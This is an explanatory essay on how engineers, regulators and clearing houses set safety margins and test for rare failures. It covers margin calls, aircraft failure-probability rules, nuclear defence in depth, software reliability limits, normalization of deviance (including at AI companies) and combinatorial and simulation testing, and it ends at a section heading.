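Volatility is the typical size of daily price changes, measured as a standard deviation. If price changes follow a bell curve, the margin for 99 per cent confidence is 2.33 times the volatility, multiplied by the square root of the number of days needed to close the position. With volatility of 1 per cent and two days to close, the margin is 2.33 × 1% × √2, or about 3.3 per cent of the position's value. Losses should exceed it in only one two-day period in 100. Extreme price moves are more common than a bell curve implies, so clearing houses also use past price changes and stress tests, and members contribute to a shared default fund.

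If volatility doubles, the requirement doubles to 6.6 per cent. A member with positions of $1 billion must find another $33 million, probably in the same week that it is paying for losses and lenders are becoming cautious. A member without the cash has to sell assets, which can raise volatility and therefore the next margin call. In March 2020, the initial margin that clearing houses demanded worldwide rose by roughly $300 billion.

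The clearing house has to raise the margin when volatility doubles, because if it stayed at 3.3 per cent, losses would exceed it in about 12 two-day periods in 100 instead of one. Raising it protects the clearing house but puts more pressure on its members. Collecting more margin before volatility rises eases this conflict. European Union rules give clearing houses three methods for doing so and require them to use at least one. The following table applies each method to the example, assuming daily volatility of 2.5 per cent in a past crisis and 1.4 per cent on average over ten years.

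| Method | Margin in calm times | Margin after volatility doubles | Extra to find in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 6.6% | 3.3 points |
| Add a buffer of 25%, and release it in a crisis | 4.1% | 6.6% | 2.5 points |
| Give past crises a weight of 25% in the calculation | 4.5% | 7.0% | 2.5 points |
| Never go below the figure for ten-year volatility | 4.6% | 6.6% | 2.0 points |

In this example, the methods cut the sudden demand by 25 to 40 per cent, but they also make members tie up 25 to 40 per cent more cash in normal times. Some members will respond by trading less, or by trading privately without a clearing house, where protection may be weaker. None of the methods removes the problem, because a floor or buffer that covered every crisis would make ordinary trading very expensive.

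When nickel prices soared in March 2022, the losses threatened to exhaust the resources that the London Metal Exchange's clearing house held against defaults, as *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* recounts. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled that day's trades, which spared traders who had bet on a fall at the expense of those who had bet on a rise.

### Do these rules cover AI-driven trading?

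Most of these safeguards already apply to AI, because they don't depend on how a trader decides what to buy. The US market access rule covers every order a broker sends to an exchange, whether it came from a person, a simple program or a neural network. Price bands, halts and margin requirements also apply however the decision was made. In December 2024 CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules apply when they use AI. Knight's failure suggests that this approach is sound, though incomplete. A working limit would have stopped Power Peg even if nobody understood the code, and the same is true of a neural network.

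Testing rules work less well for trading models that keep learning from the market. The European Union requires firms to test trading algorithms before using them and after any substantial change, and to be able to cancel all their orders at once. Testing a fixed program gives good evidence of how it will behave under the same conditions, but a learning model may behave differently a month later, and it isn't obvious when retraining counts as a substantial change. The EU's AI Act doesn't resolve this, since its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not trading.

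The larger gap is that a broker's limits cover only its own orders. If 50 firms use similar models and all sell at once, each well within its limits, no broker will block the orders. This is why central bankers have warned about AI models that might all sell together. Price bands and halts do respond to the combined selling, but only after prices have moved.

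## How do engineers and safety regulators decide how much margin is enough?

Engineers rarely know exactly how strong a part is or how heavy a load it will carry, so they make it stronger than it should need to be. The factor of safety is the load a part can bear divided by the load its designers expect it to bear. A hook that breaks at 15 tonnes and should never lift more than 10 has a factor of 1.5. Large aircraft structures usually have the same factor, while the ropes of passenger lifts commonly have a factor of around ten. A thicker rope costs little, but every extra kilogram on an aircraft increases fuel use, so aircraft makers accept a smaller factor and spend more on testing and inspection.

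### Same factor, different risk

Suppose two designs each have an average capacity of 150 and face an average load of 100, which gives both a factor of 1.5. In the first design, capacity has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 15, and load has one of 20. In the second, better materials and a more predictable load halve these figures to 7.5 and 10. Engineers compare such designs with the reliability index:

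reliability index = (average capacity − average load) ÷ √(capacity deviation² + load deviation²)

For the first design this is 50 ÷ √(15² + 20²), or 2, and for the second it is 50 ÷ 12.5, or 4. The load exceeds the capacity about 2.3 per cent of the time in the first design and about 3 times in 100,000 in the second, or about 700 times less often.

These probabilities assume that load and capacity both follow bell curves and vary independently. The safer a design looks, the more its calculated safety depends on these assumptions. If load and capacity instead follow lognormal curves, which have a longer upper tail, the second design fails about 12 times in 100,000 with the same averages and deviations. Dependence between load and capacity can matter more. In a heatwave, for example, a power line has to carry more current, and the heat also reduces how much it can safely carry. With a correlation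 of −0.5 between load and capacity, the first design fails 5 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the formula predicts, and the second fails about 50 times in 100,000, which is 16 times as often as predicted.

Hardly anyone has enough measurements to check those assumptions at failure rates as low as three in 100,000. The index is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many will fail. Building code writers also use it to set targets. The European target for ordinary buildings is 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a calculated failure rate of about 7 in 100,000 over that period.

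### Adding loads together

Building codes turn such targets into multipliers. Under the Eurocodes, the European design standards, an engineer typically multiplies a building's own weight by 1.35 and its main variable load, such as snow, by 1.5. The engineer reduces the other variable loads, typically to 60 per cent for wind and 50 per cent for snow in low-lying areas, and then multiplies them by 1.5 as well.

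Suppose a roof beam carries 100 units from the building's weight, 40 from heavy snow and 30 from a strong wind. Engineers add a margin by multiplying the weight by 1.35 and the snow and wind by 1.5, which gives 135, 60 and 45. They then reduce either the snow or the wind, whichever they aren't treating as the main load. With snow as the main load, the wind is reduced to 27 and the total is 135 + 60 + 27 = 222. With wind as the main load, the snow is reduced to 30 and the total is 135 + 45 + 30 = 210. The beam must bear the larger total, 222. Without the reductions, it would have to bear 240.

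This approach follows a rule that Carl Turkstra proposed in 1970. He reasoned that the largest total load usually occurs when one load reaches its lifetime maximum and the others have ordinary values. If heavy snow and strong wind each occur on one day in 1,000, independently, they coincide about once in 2,700 years. But the rule is unsafe if the same storms bring both. If half the days of heavy snow also have strong wind, the two coincide about once in five and a half years.

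Designing for one extreme load combined with ordinary levels of the others can be unsafe when a load lasts a long time, since snow that lies all winter will still be there when the next gale arrives. It can also be unsafe when two fairly high loads add up to more than one extreme load and one ordinary one, or when one load weakens the structure before the next arrives, as when an earthquake damages a building's fire protection and also starts a fire. Engineers can allow only for the links they know about, which they do by treating the linked loads as a single event. For a coastal structure, they can take the wind, waves and storm surge from the same storm.

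Aviation regulators use similar reasoning when a failed system changes the loads on an aircraft's structure. Some aircraft have computers that move the control surfaces to reduce the effect of gusts, and if these computers fail, the wings face heavier loads. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which changed the US rules for large aircraft, allows a smaller factor of safety when such a failure is rare. For the rest of the flight after the failure, the factor depends on the failure rate multiplied by the average time the aircraft spends in the failed state. A failure that happens more than once in 1,000 flight hours still needs the full factor of 1.5, and the crew must receive an indication if the factor falls below 1.25.

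### One in a billion flight hours

Flight controls, hydraulics and electronics can fail without anything breaking under load, and a factor of safety cannot guard against such failures. The US rule for these systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, sets stricter limits on the likelihood of failures with worse effects. The limits below come from the FAA's 2024 guidance on complying with the rule, *System Design and Analysis*.

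| Class | Typical effect | Average limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

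According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted system failures to cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion flight hours.

Engineers can tell little about the total risk from the limit for one condition unless they know how many conditions there are. Suppose 5,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 375 million hours in all. A single condition exactly at its limit would cause 0.4 accidents on average, but 100 such conditions would cause about 38. The limits are adequate only if most conditions stay well below them. The FAA says these limits, which date from the Concorde programme, are not accident-rate goals, and that the method as a whole has produced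 acceptable safety in service. It also won't accept a design on the number alone if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe matters at least as much. Designers must assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however unlikely. If they cannot show that several failures are independent, those failures count as one. A manufacturer therefore cannot multiply the small failure probabilities of two components while ignoring a power supply they share. To find shared causes, engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They also consider outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre, and look for design or maintenance mistakes that could affect every backup.

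Bad weather can be part of a combination. The FAA's guidance lists probabilities that manufacturers may use, such as one flight in 100 for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off or landing. Manufacturers may multiply this by the probability of a system failure only if the two events are independent or the calculation accounts for any link between them. If the aircraft is designed to operate in a particular condition, they should usually treat that condition as certain.

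The rule depends heavily on how the manufacturer classifies each failure, which in turn depends on what it expects the pilots to do. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly, which kept MCAS outside the ban on single failures. The FAA still considers it impractical to calculate the probability of crew errors. In its guidance, it instead asks manufacturers to check that pilots will recognise a warning and have time to act, and to consider what happens if they don't. This is better than relying on an untested assumption, but someone must still test the warnings and workload that pilots would face in a real failure.

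### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

A low average risk can hide a small number of very dangerous flights. Suppose an aircraft is safe unless two things fail, and one of them can fail without anyone noticing. Most aircraft of this type have no hidden failure and almost no risk. A few are one failure away from disaster, perhaps for months, and their passengers face a much higher risk than the average.

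Before the 2024 rule, US regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying such an aircraft. The rule requires manufacturers to eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical and otherwise to shorten the time they can last. When a catastrophe needs only two failures, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must first show that adding further protection is impractical. The pair must then meet two limits as well as the average of one in a billion:

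- The chance that the hidden failure is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000.
- If the hidden failure is present, the chance of a catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

Engineers check these limits with a fault tree, which starts from the catastrophe and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The following tree, adapted from an example in the FAA's guidance, concerns a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. The reverser deploys in flight if either of two pairs of failures occurs. The failures are independent, and the aircraft's computers report active failures immediately.

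| | Pair 1: false command and broken lock | Pair 2: leaking valve and failed pressure switch |
|---|---|---|
| Active failure, per hour | Command: 1 in 10 million | Valve: 5 in 100,000 |
| Hidden failure, per hour | Lock: 4 in a million | Switch: 1 in a million |
| Time between checks of the hidden part | 1,000 hours | 10 hours |
| Chance that the hidden failure is present just before a check | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
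| Chance of a catastrophe, per hour | 0.4 in a billion | 0.5 in a billion |

The total is 0.9 in a billion, so the design meets the average limit, but it fails the new rule twice. In pair 1, the lock is too likely to be broken. Checking it every 250 hours would fix this by lowering the chance to 1 in 1,000. In pair 2, the switch is rarely broken, but an aircraft with a broken switch has a 5 in 100,000 chance of disaster every hour, which is 50,000 times the usual limit. More frequent checks would not change that figure, so the manufacturer must make the valve five times more reliable or add a third barrier. With a better valve and more frequent checks of the lock, the total falls to 0.2 in a billion.

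A design cannot use the full allowance under both new limits. If a hidden failure is present 1 time in 1,000 and the other failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring, the chance of both together is 1 in 100 million, ten times the average limit.

Lauda Air Flight 004, a Boeing 767, was lost in 1991 after a thrust reverser deployed over Thailand. Regulators then required a third lock for the reverser, so that a catastrophe would need three failures instead of two.

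The calculation holds only if airlines carry out the checks on time, so the rule makes the necessary checks mandatory maintenance tasks. The FAA cites Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 and killed all 88 people aboard. Part of the mechanism that moves the horizontal stabilizer had worn out because it had too little lubrication.

The FAA originally proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to every dangerous hidden failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover failures that could do harm only together with three or four others. The FAA moved that requirement to its guidance as one way to comply. It also exempted a hidden failure if the system would meet its targets even with that failure present. The exemption is reasonable because the manufacturer can't count on the failure being rare to meet those targets.

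But the two numerical limits apply only to pairs of failures. A combination of three has to meet only the general requirements, even if two of the failures can stay hidden for years. The rule also took years to adopt. An advisory group recommended it in 2010, and Europe adopted a similar one in 2020. The American version applies to new designs and some major changes to old ones, so many aircraft now in service will never have to meet it.

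### Factories and nuclear plants

Many factories and chemical plants follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, or standards based on it. Engineers first work out how much a safety system must reduce a risk. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate a burst once in 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown system must then fail no more than once in every 2,000 times it is needed.

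The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 equipment fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and each level above that is ten times stricter. The shutdown system in the example needs level 3, or between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 10,000. Equipment that works continuously has hourly limits instead, which reach one dangerous failure in a billion hours at level 4.

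Unlike the aviation rule, IEC 61508 allows some designs in which a single failure could cause a disaster. Equipment without a backup can reach level 3 if enough of its faults are harmless or it detects enough of the dangerous ones. Only level 4 always requires redundancy. This flexibility suits a standard that covers everything from machine guards to chemical reactors, but it makes safety depend more on the calculated probabilities.

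Those calculations are wrong if the same fault creates the danger and disables the protection. If one sensor both controls the pressure and triggers the shutdown, a false low reading raises the pressure and prevents the shutdown. Separate equipment can still fail together if nobody maintains it. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it did not work because staff had not fitted a padlock it needed. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

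Under the nuclear single-failure criterion, designers assume an accident, such as a burst coolant pipe, and then the worst additional failure of one component in a safety system that responds to it. The system must still perform its function. The criterion doesn't use probabilities, and it is similar to the N-1 rule for power grids. Several failures with one cause count as one, as they do in aviation, but someone has to think of the cause, such as the closed valves at Three Mile Island.

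With defence in depth, engineers go further and assume that a whole layer of protection may fail, perhaps for a reason nobody has imagined. In a nuclear plant, the first layer is careful design and operation. The next layers are controls that correct small deviations, emergency systems for accidents, measures to contain the damage if the core melts, and plans to protect people nearby. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling did not save the core, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside.

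The layers help only if one event cannot disable them all. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted. American regulators then required plants to have portable pumps and generators that could keep the fuel cool after many kinds of disaster.

Adding layers of protection works better against rare combinations of failures than the single-failure criterion does, because engineers don't have to list the combinations in advance. But this approach has no rule for when to stop adding layers. American nuclear regulators therefore also estimate probabilities, and use one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation as a benchmark.

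### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers can measure how often a type of valve breaks. A program, which does not wear out, fails when it receives an input it handles wrongly, as the British flight-plan system did. Its failure rate is the rate at which such inputs arrive, and nobody can calculate that for faults they have not found. No feasible amount of testing could demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours either.

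Regulators look at how carefully the developer worked because, as the FAA explains, testing a complex system exhaustively is impossible or impractical. The FAA says development should be more rigorous the more harm a failure could do. For software, it accepts an industry standard called DO-178, whose five levels run from E, for software that cannot affect safety, to A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels closer to A require more checks that the code meets its requirements, and people independent of the developers must do more of the checking.

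At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. If a decision depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, testing every combination would take more than a million tests, but meeting this requirement can take as few as 21. These tests are good at finding a condition that the code ignores, but they leave nearly all the combinations untested.

Critics object that nobody has shown how much safer each level makes the software. John McDermid, a British software-safety researcher, raised this objection in a 2001 paper, *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Academies recommended that developers state exactly which properties their software must have and give evidence that it has them, because following a process would not be enough. Leveson adds that software usually contributes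 to accidents because its requirements are wrong, which careful coding cannot correct; MCAS, for example, did what Boeing had specified.

Littlewood and John Rushby, a British computer scientist, suggested in 2012 that rigorous development could support a different kind of probability, the chance that a program has no dangerous faults. If experts are 99 per cent sure that it has none, and a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 hours, the average risk is one failure in a million hours. Careful work can therefore justify more confidence than testing alone, but the 99 per cent is still a judgement.

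Coding errors have caused very few airliner accidents, which is the best evidence for the present approach. However, aircraft makers also use backups, cautious designs and long flight tests, so the record does not show how much of the safety comes from the standard.

### How margins shrink over time

A margin that was large enough when a regulator approved a design can shrink in use. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a model of this in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). In it, daily work takes place inside three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money beyond the first, its staff have too much work beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers look for savings and employees look for easier ways to work, so both push daily practice towards the third boundary.

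Risk can increase without anyone deciding to take more of it. Rasmussen thought defence in depth could even hide the increase, because bypassing one of several protections usually has no visible effect. One team may skip a check while another postpones a repair, without either knowing that the other has reduced the same margin.

A record without failures gives little warning of this. Suppose the second design from earlier, with a reliability index of 4, meets one peak load a year, and the average peak slowly rises from 100 to 120. The index falls to 2.4, and the chance of failure in a year rises about 260-fold, from about 3 in 100,000 to 8 in 1,000. Even at that higher risk, the design has a 92 per cent chance of going ten years without a failure.

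The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied such a process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. After earlier flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded some of these rings, in one case by a third of the radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only with about three times as much erosion, which NASA called a safety factor of three.

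The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission investigating the accident, rejected that description. The designers had not expected the rings to erode at all, so the erosion showed that they did not understand the joint. Dividing the damage a ring could survive by the damage seen so far did not give a real factor of safety, since nobody knew how much the rings would erode on the next flight.

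In her study of the Challenger disaster, Diane Vaughan found that engineers examined the damage to the boosters' O-rings after each flight, judged it acceptable under NASA's procedures, and started the next decision from that judgement. She called this the normalization of deviance. She found no evidence that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the O-rings might not seal in the cold. Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA challenged the advice. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but the cold stiffened both.

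Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building the most capable AI models show the same pattern. They identify four causes of drift in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX cases, and find all four in AI companies:

- Pressure to produce: companies compete to release models first, so people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous.
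- Reassurance from past success: companies treat good test scores and earlier releases without a disaster as evidence that the next model is safe.
- Information that does not reach decision-makers: safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, and several have resigned because they thought products were taking priority.
- Weak outside oversight: companies write their own safety policies, test their own models and enforce the results, much as Boeing employees did certification work on behalf of the FAA.

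The argument about past success is sound even if the rest of the comparison fails. A more capable model can do different things and people use it differently, so earlier releases are weak evidence about it. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring separate evidence of safety for each new model. They also recommend that the people with authority to stop a release not report to those under pressure to ship it.

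The paper gives much weaker evidence that AI companies are heading for a disaster. Its three cases all ended in serious accidents, and it does not compare them with organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves. It also cites a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in all five industries examined. If the pattern is that common, finding it in AI companies does little to show how likely a disaster is. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is "consistent with" drift but does not prove it. It also notes that AI companies are more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was, and that dangerous behaviour in a model is harder to measure than damage to an O-ring.

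They also propose testing the idea by comparing successive versions of the companies' published safety policies with the dates of rival releases and new safety findings. It would suggest drift if companies loosened their rules after a competitor's release, and learning if they changed them in response to new evidence about risk.

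## Can dangerous combinations be found before they cause harm?

The most direct way to look for dangerous combinations is to run a system under realistic conditions until it fails, but this takes far too long when failures are rare. Engineers therefore also choose tests that cover many combinations at once, make rare events common in simulations, analyse designs on paper, and deliberately break parts of working systems. These methods find many faults, but all of them can miss conditions nobody thought to include.

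### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate. If it is due to fail three times in a test, on average, it still has a 5 per cent chance of getting through without failing. After n hours without a failure, testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that:

failure rate per hour ≤ 3 ÷ n

After 3,000 hours without a failure, testers can claim only that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 hours. To support the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours, they need three billion failure-free hours, which would take a single copy running continuously about 340,000 years. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 200 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7.

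Two 1993 papers examined ways around this limit and found none that worked for the strictest targets. One method is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, tried this on a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one correction and 0.08 per cent after six. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

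They also showed how a long test can mislead people about redundant programs. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A 100-year test has a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the programs fail independently, which would imply one joint failure in 10 billion hours and make the pair look 1,000 times safer than it is.

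Testing is more practical for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same target in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed saves no time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how well a clean record predicts future reliability. If engineers know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. If they know only that a developer's last ten projects succeeded, there is still about an 8 per cent chance that the next one will fall short.

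Engineers also cannot test software as they test a beam, by loading it beyond normal use. A beam that holds 15 tonnes will hold 10, but a program that handles heavy traffic may fail on one unusual message. Littlewood and Strigini attribute software failures to "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than to an excess of some measurable stress. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A system with 1,000 such faults would still fail about once every five years.

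Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that engineers then have to worry more about whether the test equipment is trustworthy and can recognise a wrong answer. Some targets have also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant designed in the 1980s or earlier, was allowed to fail once in 10 million demands, whereas the system for a newer design may fail only once in a billion.

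### The miles needed to test a self-driving car

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would support the same claim about injuries.

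*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This is a fair warning about small samples, but the 8.8 billion figure assumes about 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well. The 275 million figure does not use the approximation.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the car and its use stay the same. Strigini, who agrees with the conclusion, states this assumption in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Companies update their software often, and miles driven with one version are weaker evidence about the next. Kalra and Paddock used their estimate to argue against relying on test drives before release. A company can still collect the miles in service, as Waymo has done on a large scale, but the public then shares the risk.

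### Covering combinations with fewer tests

Testers can create combinations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. Suppose a car's braking software might behave differently in rain, at night or when towing a trailer. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two conditions.

| Test | Rain | Night | Trailer |
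|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Combinatorial testing saves much more work when there are many settings, because each test covers many small combinations at once. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten settings, and each group of three has eight possible combinations, which makes 960 three-setting combinations to cover. Kuhn (2012) shows that 13 tests can cover all 960.

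Those 13 tests will trigger any failure that needs only three particular settings, but they may miss one that needs four. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore studied how many conditions real failures had required. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Testing every pair of settings would have detected 97 per cent of the faults in a set of recalled medical devices, and none needed more than four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70 per cent of failures, and none needed more than six.

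Kuhn (2024) reported that a larger collection of software still contained no failure involving more than six factors. If that limit holds, testers can get nearly the same results as exhaustive testing with far less work. Twenty inputs with ten values each have 100 billion billion combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

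The limit was observed in known failures, which may be simpler than the unknown ones. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and engineers can more easily reproduce and explain a failure that needs two conditions than one that needs eight. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* also says the method cannot guarantee finding every defect.

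Combinatorial testing works less well when failures depend on the order or timing of events. The Qantas A330's computers could handle one false spike but not two that came 1.2 seconds apart, so testers would have had to vary the gap as well as the readings. Testers also have to group continuous quantities, such as speed, into ranges, and may miss a fault that occurs only in a narrow part of a range.

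Above all, testers have to know which settings to vary. The British flight-plan failure needed just three conditions, but someone would have had to list "two waypoints share a code" as a condition to test. Otherwise, testing every combination of the other settings would have found the failure only by luck.

### Does the six-factor limit hold for machine learning?

Nobody has established that testing combinations of named conditions reliably finds dangerous failures in image-recognition networks. Conventional programs make decisions based on a limited number of such conditions, such as altitude or speed, whereas an image-recognition network combines thousands of pixel values. A tester can describe an image with a short list such as rain, night and pedestrian, but the network's output may depend on something not on the list, such as the pattern on a coat.

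Researchers have still found uses for the method. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) used it to choose images of handwritten digits and reports that this could produce harder tests and more robust models. Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021) applied it to driving in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*. These studies show that combinations are useful for choosing data, a much weaker claim than that six factors are enough. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, say only that such ideas "can add confidence", and NIST describes testing autonomous systems that contain neural networks as an unsolved problem.

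### Making rare events common in a simulation

In a realistic simulation, crashes are as rare as they are on the road. Importance sampling makes them common and then corrects for having done so. Engineers raise the probability of dangerous conditions and give each simulated run a weight:

weight = probability of those conditions in reality ÷ their probability in the simulation

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard on one trip in 1,000, and a self-driving car's radar cuts out at the critical moment on one trip in 1,000. If the two are independent, they coincide on one trip in a million. To estimate how often the combination leads to a crash, engineers make each condition occur in half of their simulated trips. A trip with both then has a weight of (0.001 × 0.001) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.000004.

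If 1,000 simulated trips produce 100 crashes, all with both conditions present, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.000004 ÷ 1,000, or 4 in 10 million trips. An ordinary simulation would need about 250 million trips to produce as many crashes.

The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends on the probabilities the engineers put in. If storms cause both hard braking and radar trouble, the two might coincide on one trip in 10,000 instead of one in a million. The correct weight, and therefore the crash rate, would then be 100 times as high.

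Importance sampling can also miss crashes that have another cause. Suppose the car hits a stationary lorry on one in 100,000 of the trips when the radar is working and nobody brakes. Only about 250 of the 1,000 simulated trips have neither dangerous condition, so the engineers have about a one-in-400 chance of seeing this crash. They would almost certainly report 4 crashes in 10 million trips, with a statistical error of about 10 per cent, even though the true rate was 26 times as high.

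Vehicles in real traffic make too many choices every second for anyone to work out by hand which ones to make more common in testing. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, to train simulated vehicles to take risks at the moments most likely to cause a crash. Almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the software nothing to learn from, so they removed those moments from the training data. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. At those rates, a test that required 275 million miles would require between 2,750 and 275,000.

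The speed-up applies only to dangers that the simulator includes. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about half the true rate. If the simulator has no fallen power lines, the car will never encounter one, however many miles it drives. Simulated traffic on a test track also cannot show whether the car's sensors would detect real vehicles.

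*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a related University of Michigan project, combined 14 standard driving scenarios with a simulation of this kind. An open-source driving system passed six of the scenarios and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed unsafe situations the researchers had not known about. These results show that the approach can expose a poor driving system, but finding the rare failures of a good one is much harder.

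### Looking for unsafe commands

Simulations and tests need a working system, or at least a detailed model of one. Engineers can start earlier with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson developed because accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. It looks for unsafe commands rather than broken parts. For an automatic emergency braking system, the analysis has four steps.

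1. The engineers name the harm to avoid, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to it. In this case, the car might get too close to something ahead, or brake so suddenly that the vehicle behind hits it.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls the car. A computer commands the brakes, sensors tell it the distance and speed, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator.
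3. They ask how each command could be unsafe, using the four categories in the table below.
4. They ask why each unsafe command might occur, and write requirements to prevent it.

| Problem with the braking command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The computer does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Given when it is unsafe | The computer brakes hard for a harmless shadow, with a lorry close behind |
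| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer brakes when it is too late to avoid a crash |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The computer releases the brakes before the danger has passed |

In the last example, the sudden braking might throw the driver forward, so that a foot presses the accelerator. The computer would treat this as an override and release the brakes. The car would then hit the obstacle even though the pedal, computer and brakes had all worked as designed. Engineers could prevent this by requiring a longer or firmer press to override emergency braking.

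A fault tree can include this case if its author thinks of it, but STPA prompts the author to look for it. In a 2015 experiment, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students analyse three systems, one of them an anti-lock brake. The students found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA than with fault trees or failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works through the ways each part can fail. STPA took beginners longer. In a 2019 case study, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a collision-avoidance system. STPA revealed more software errors and FMEA revealed more component failures, so it makes sense to use both.

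Neither study shows that STPA prevents more accidents. The method gives no probabilities, so engineers may end up with hundreds of scenarios and little guidance on which to fix first. It can also miss anything left out of the diagram, so an analysis of the new signalling at Joo Koon would have needed to include the old trackside circuits.

### Breaking things on purpose

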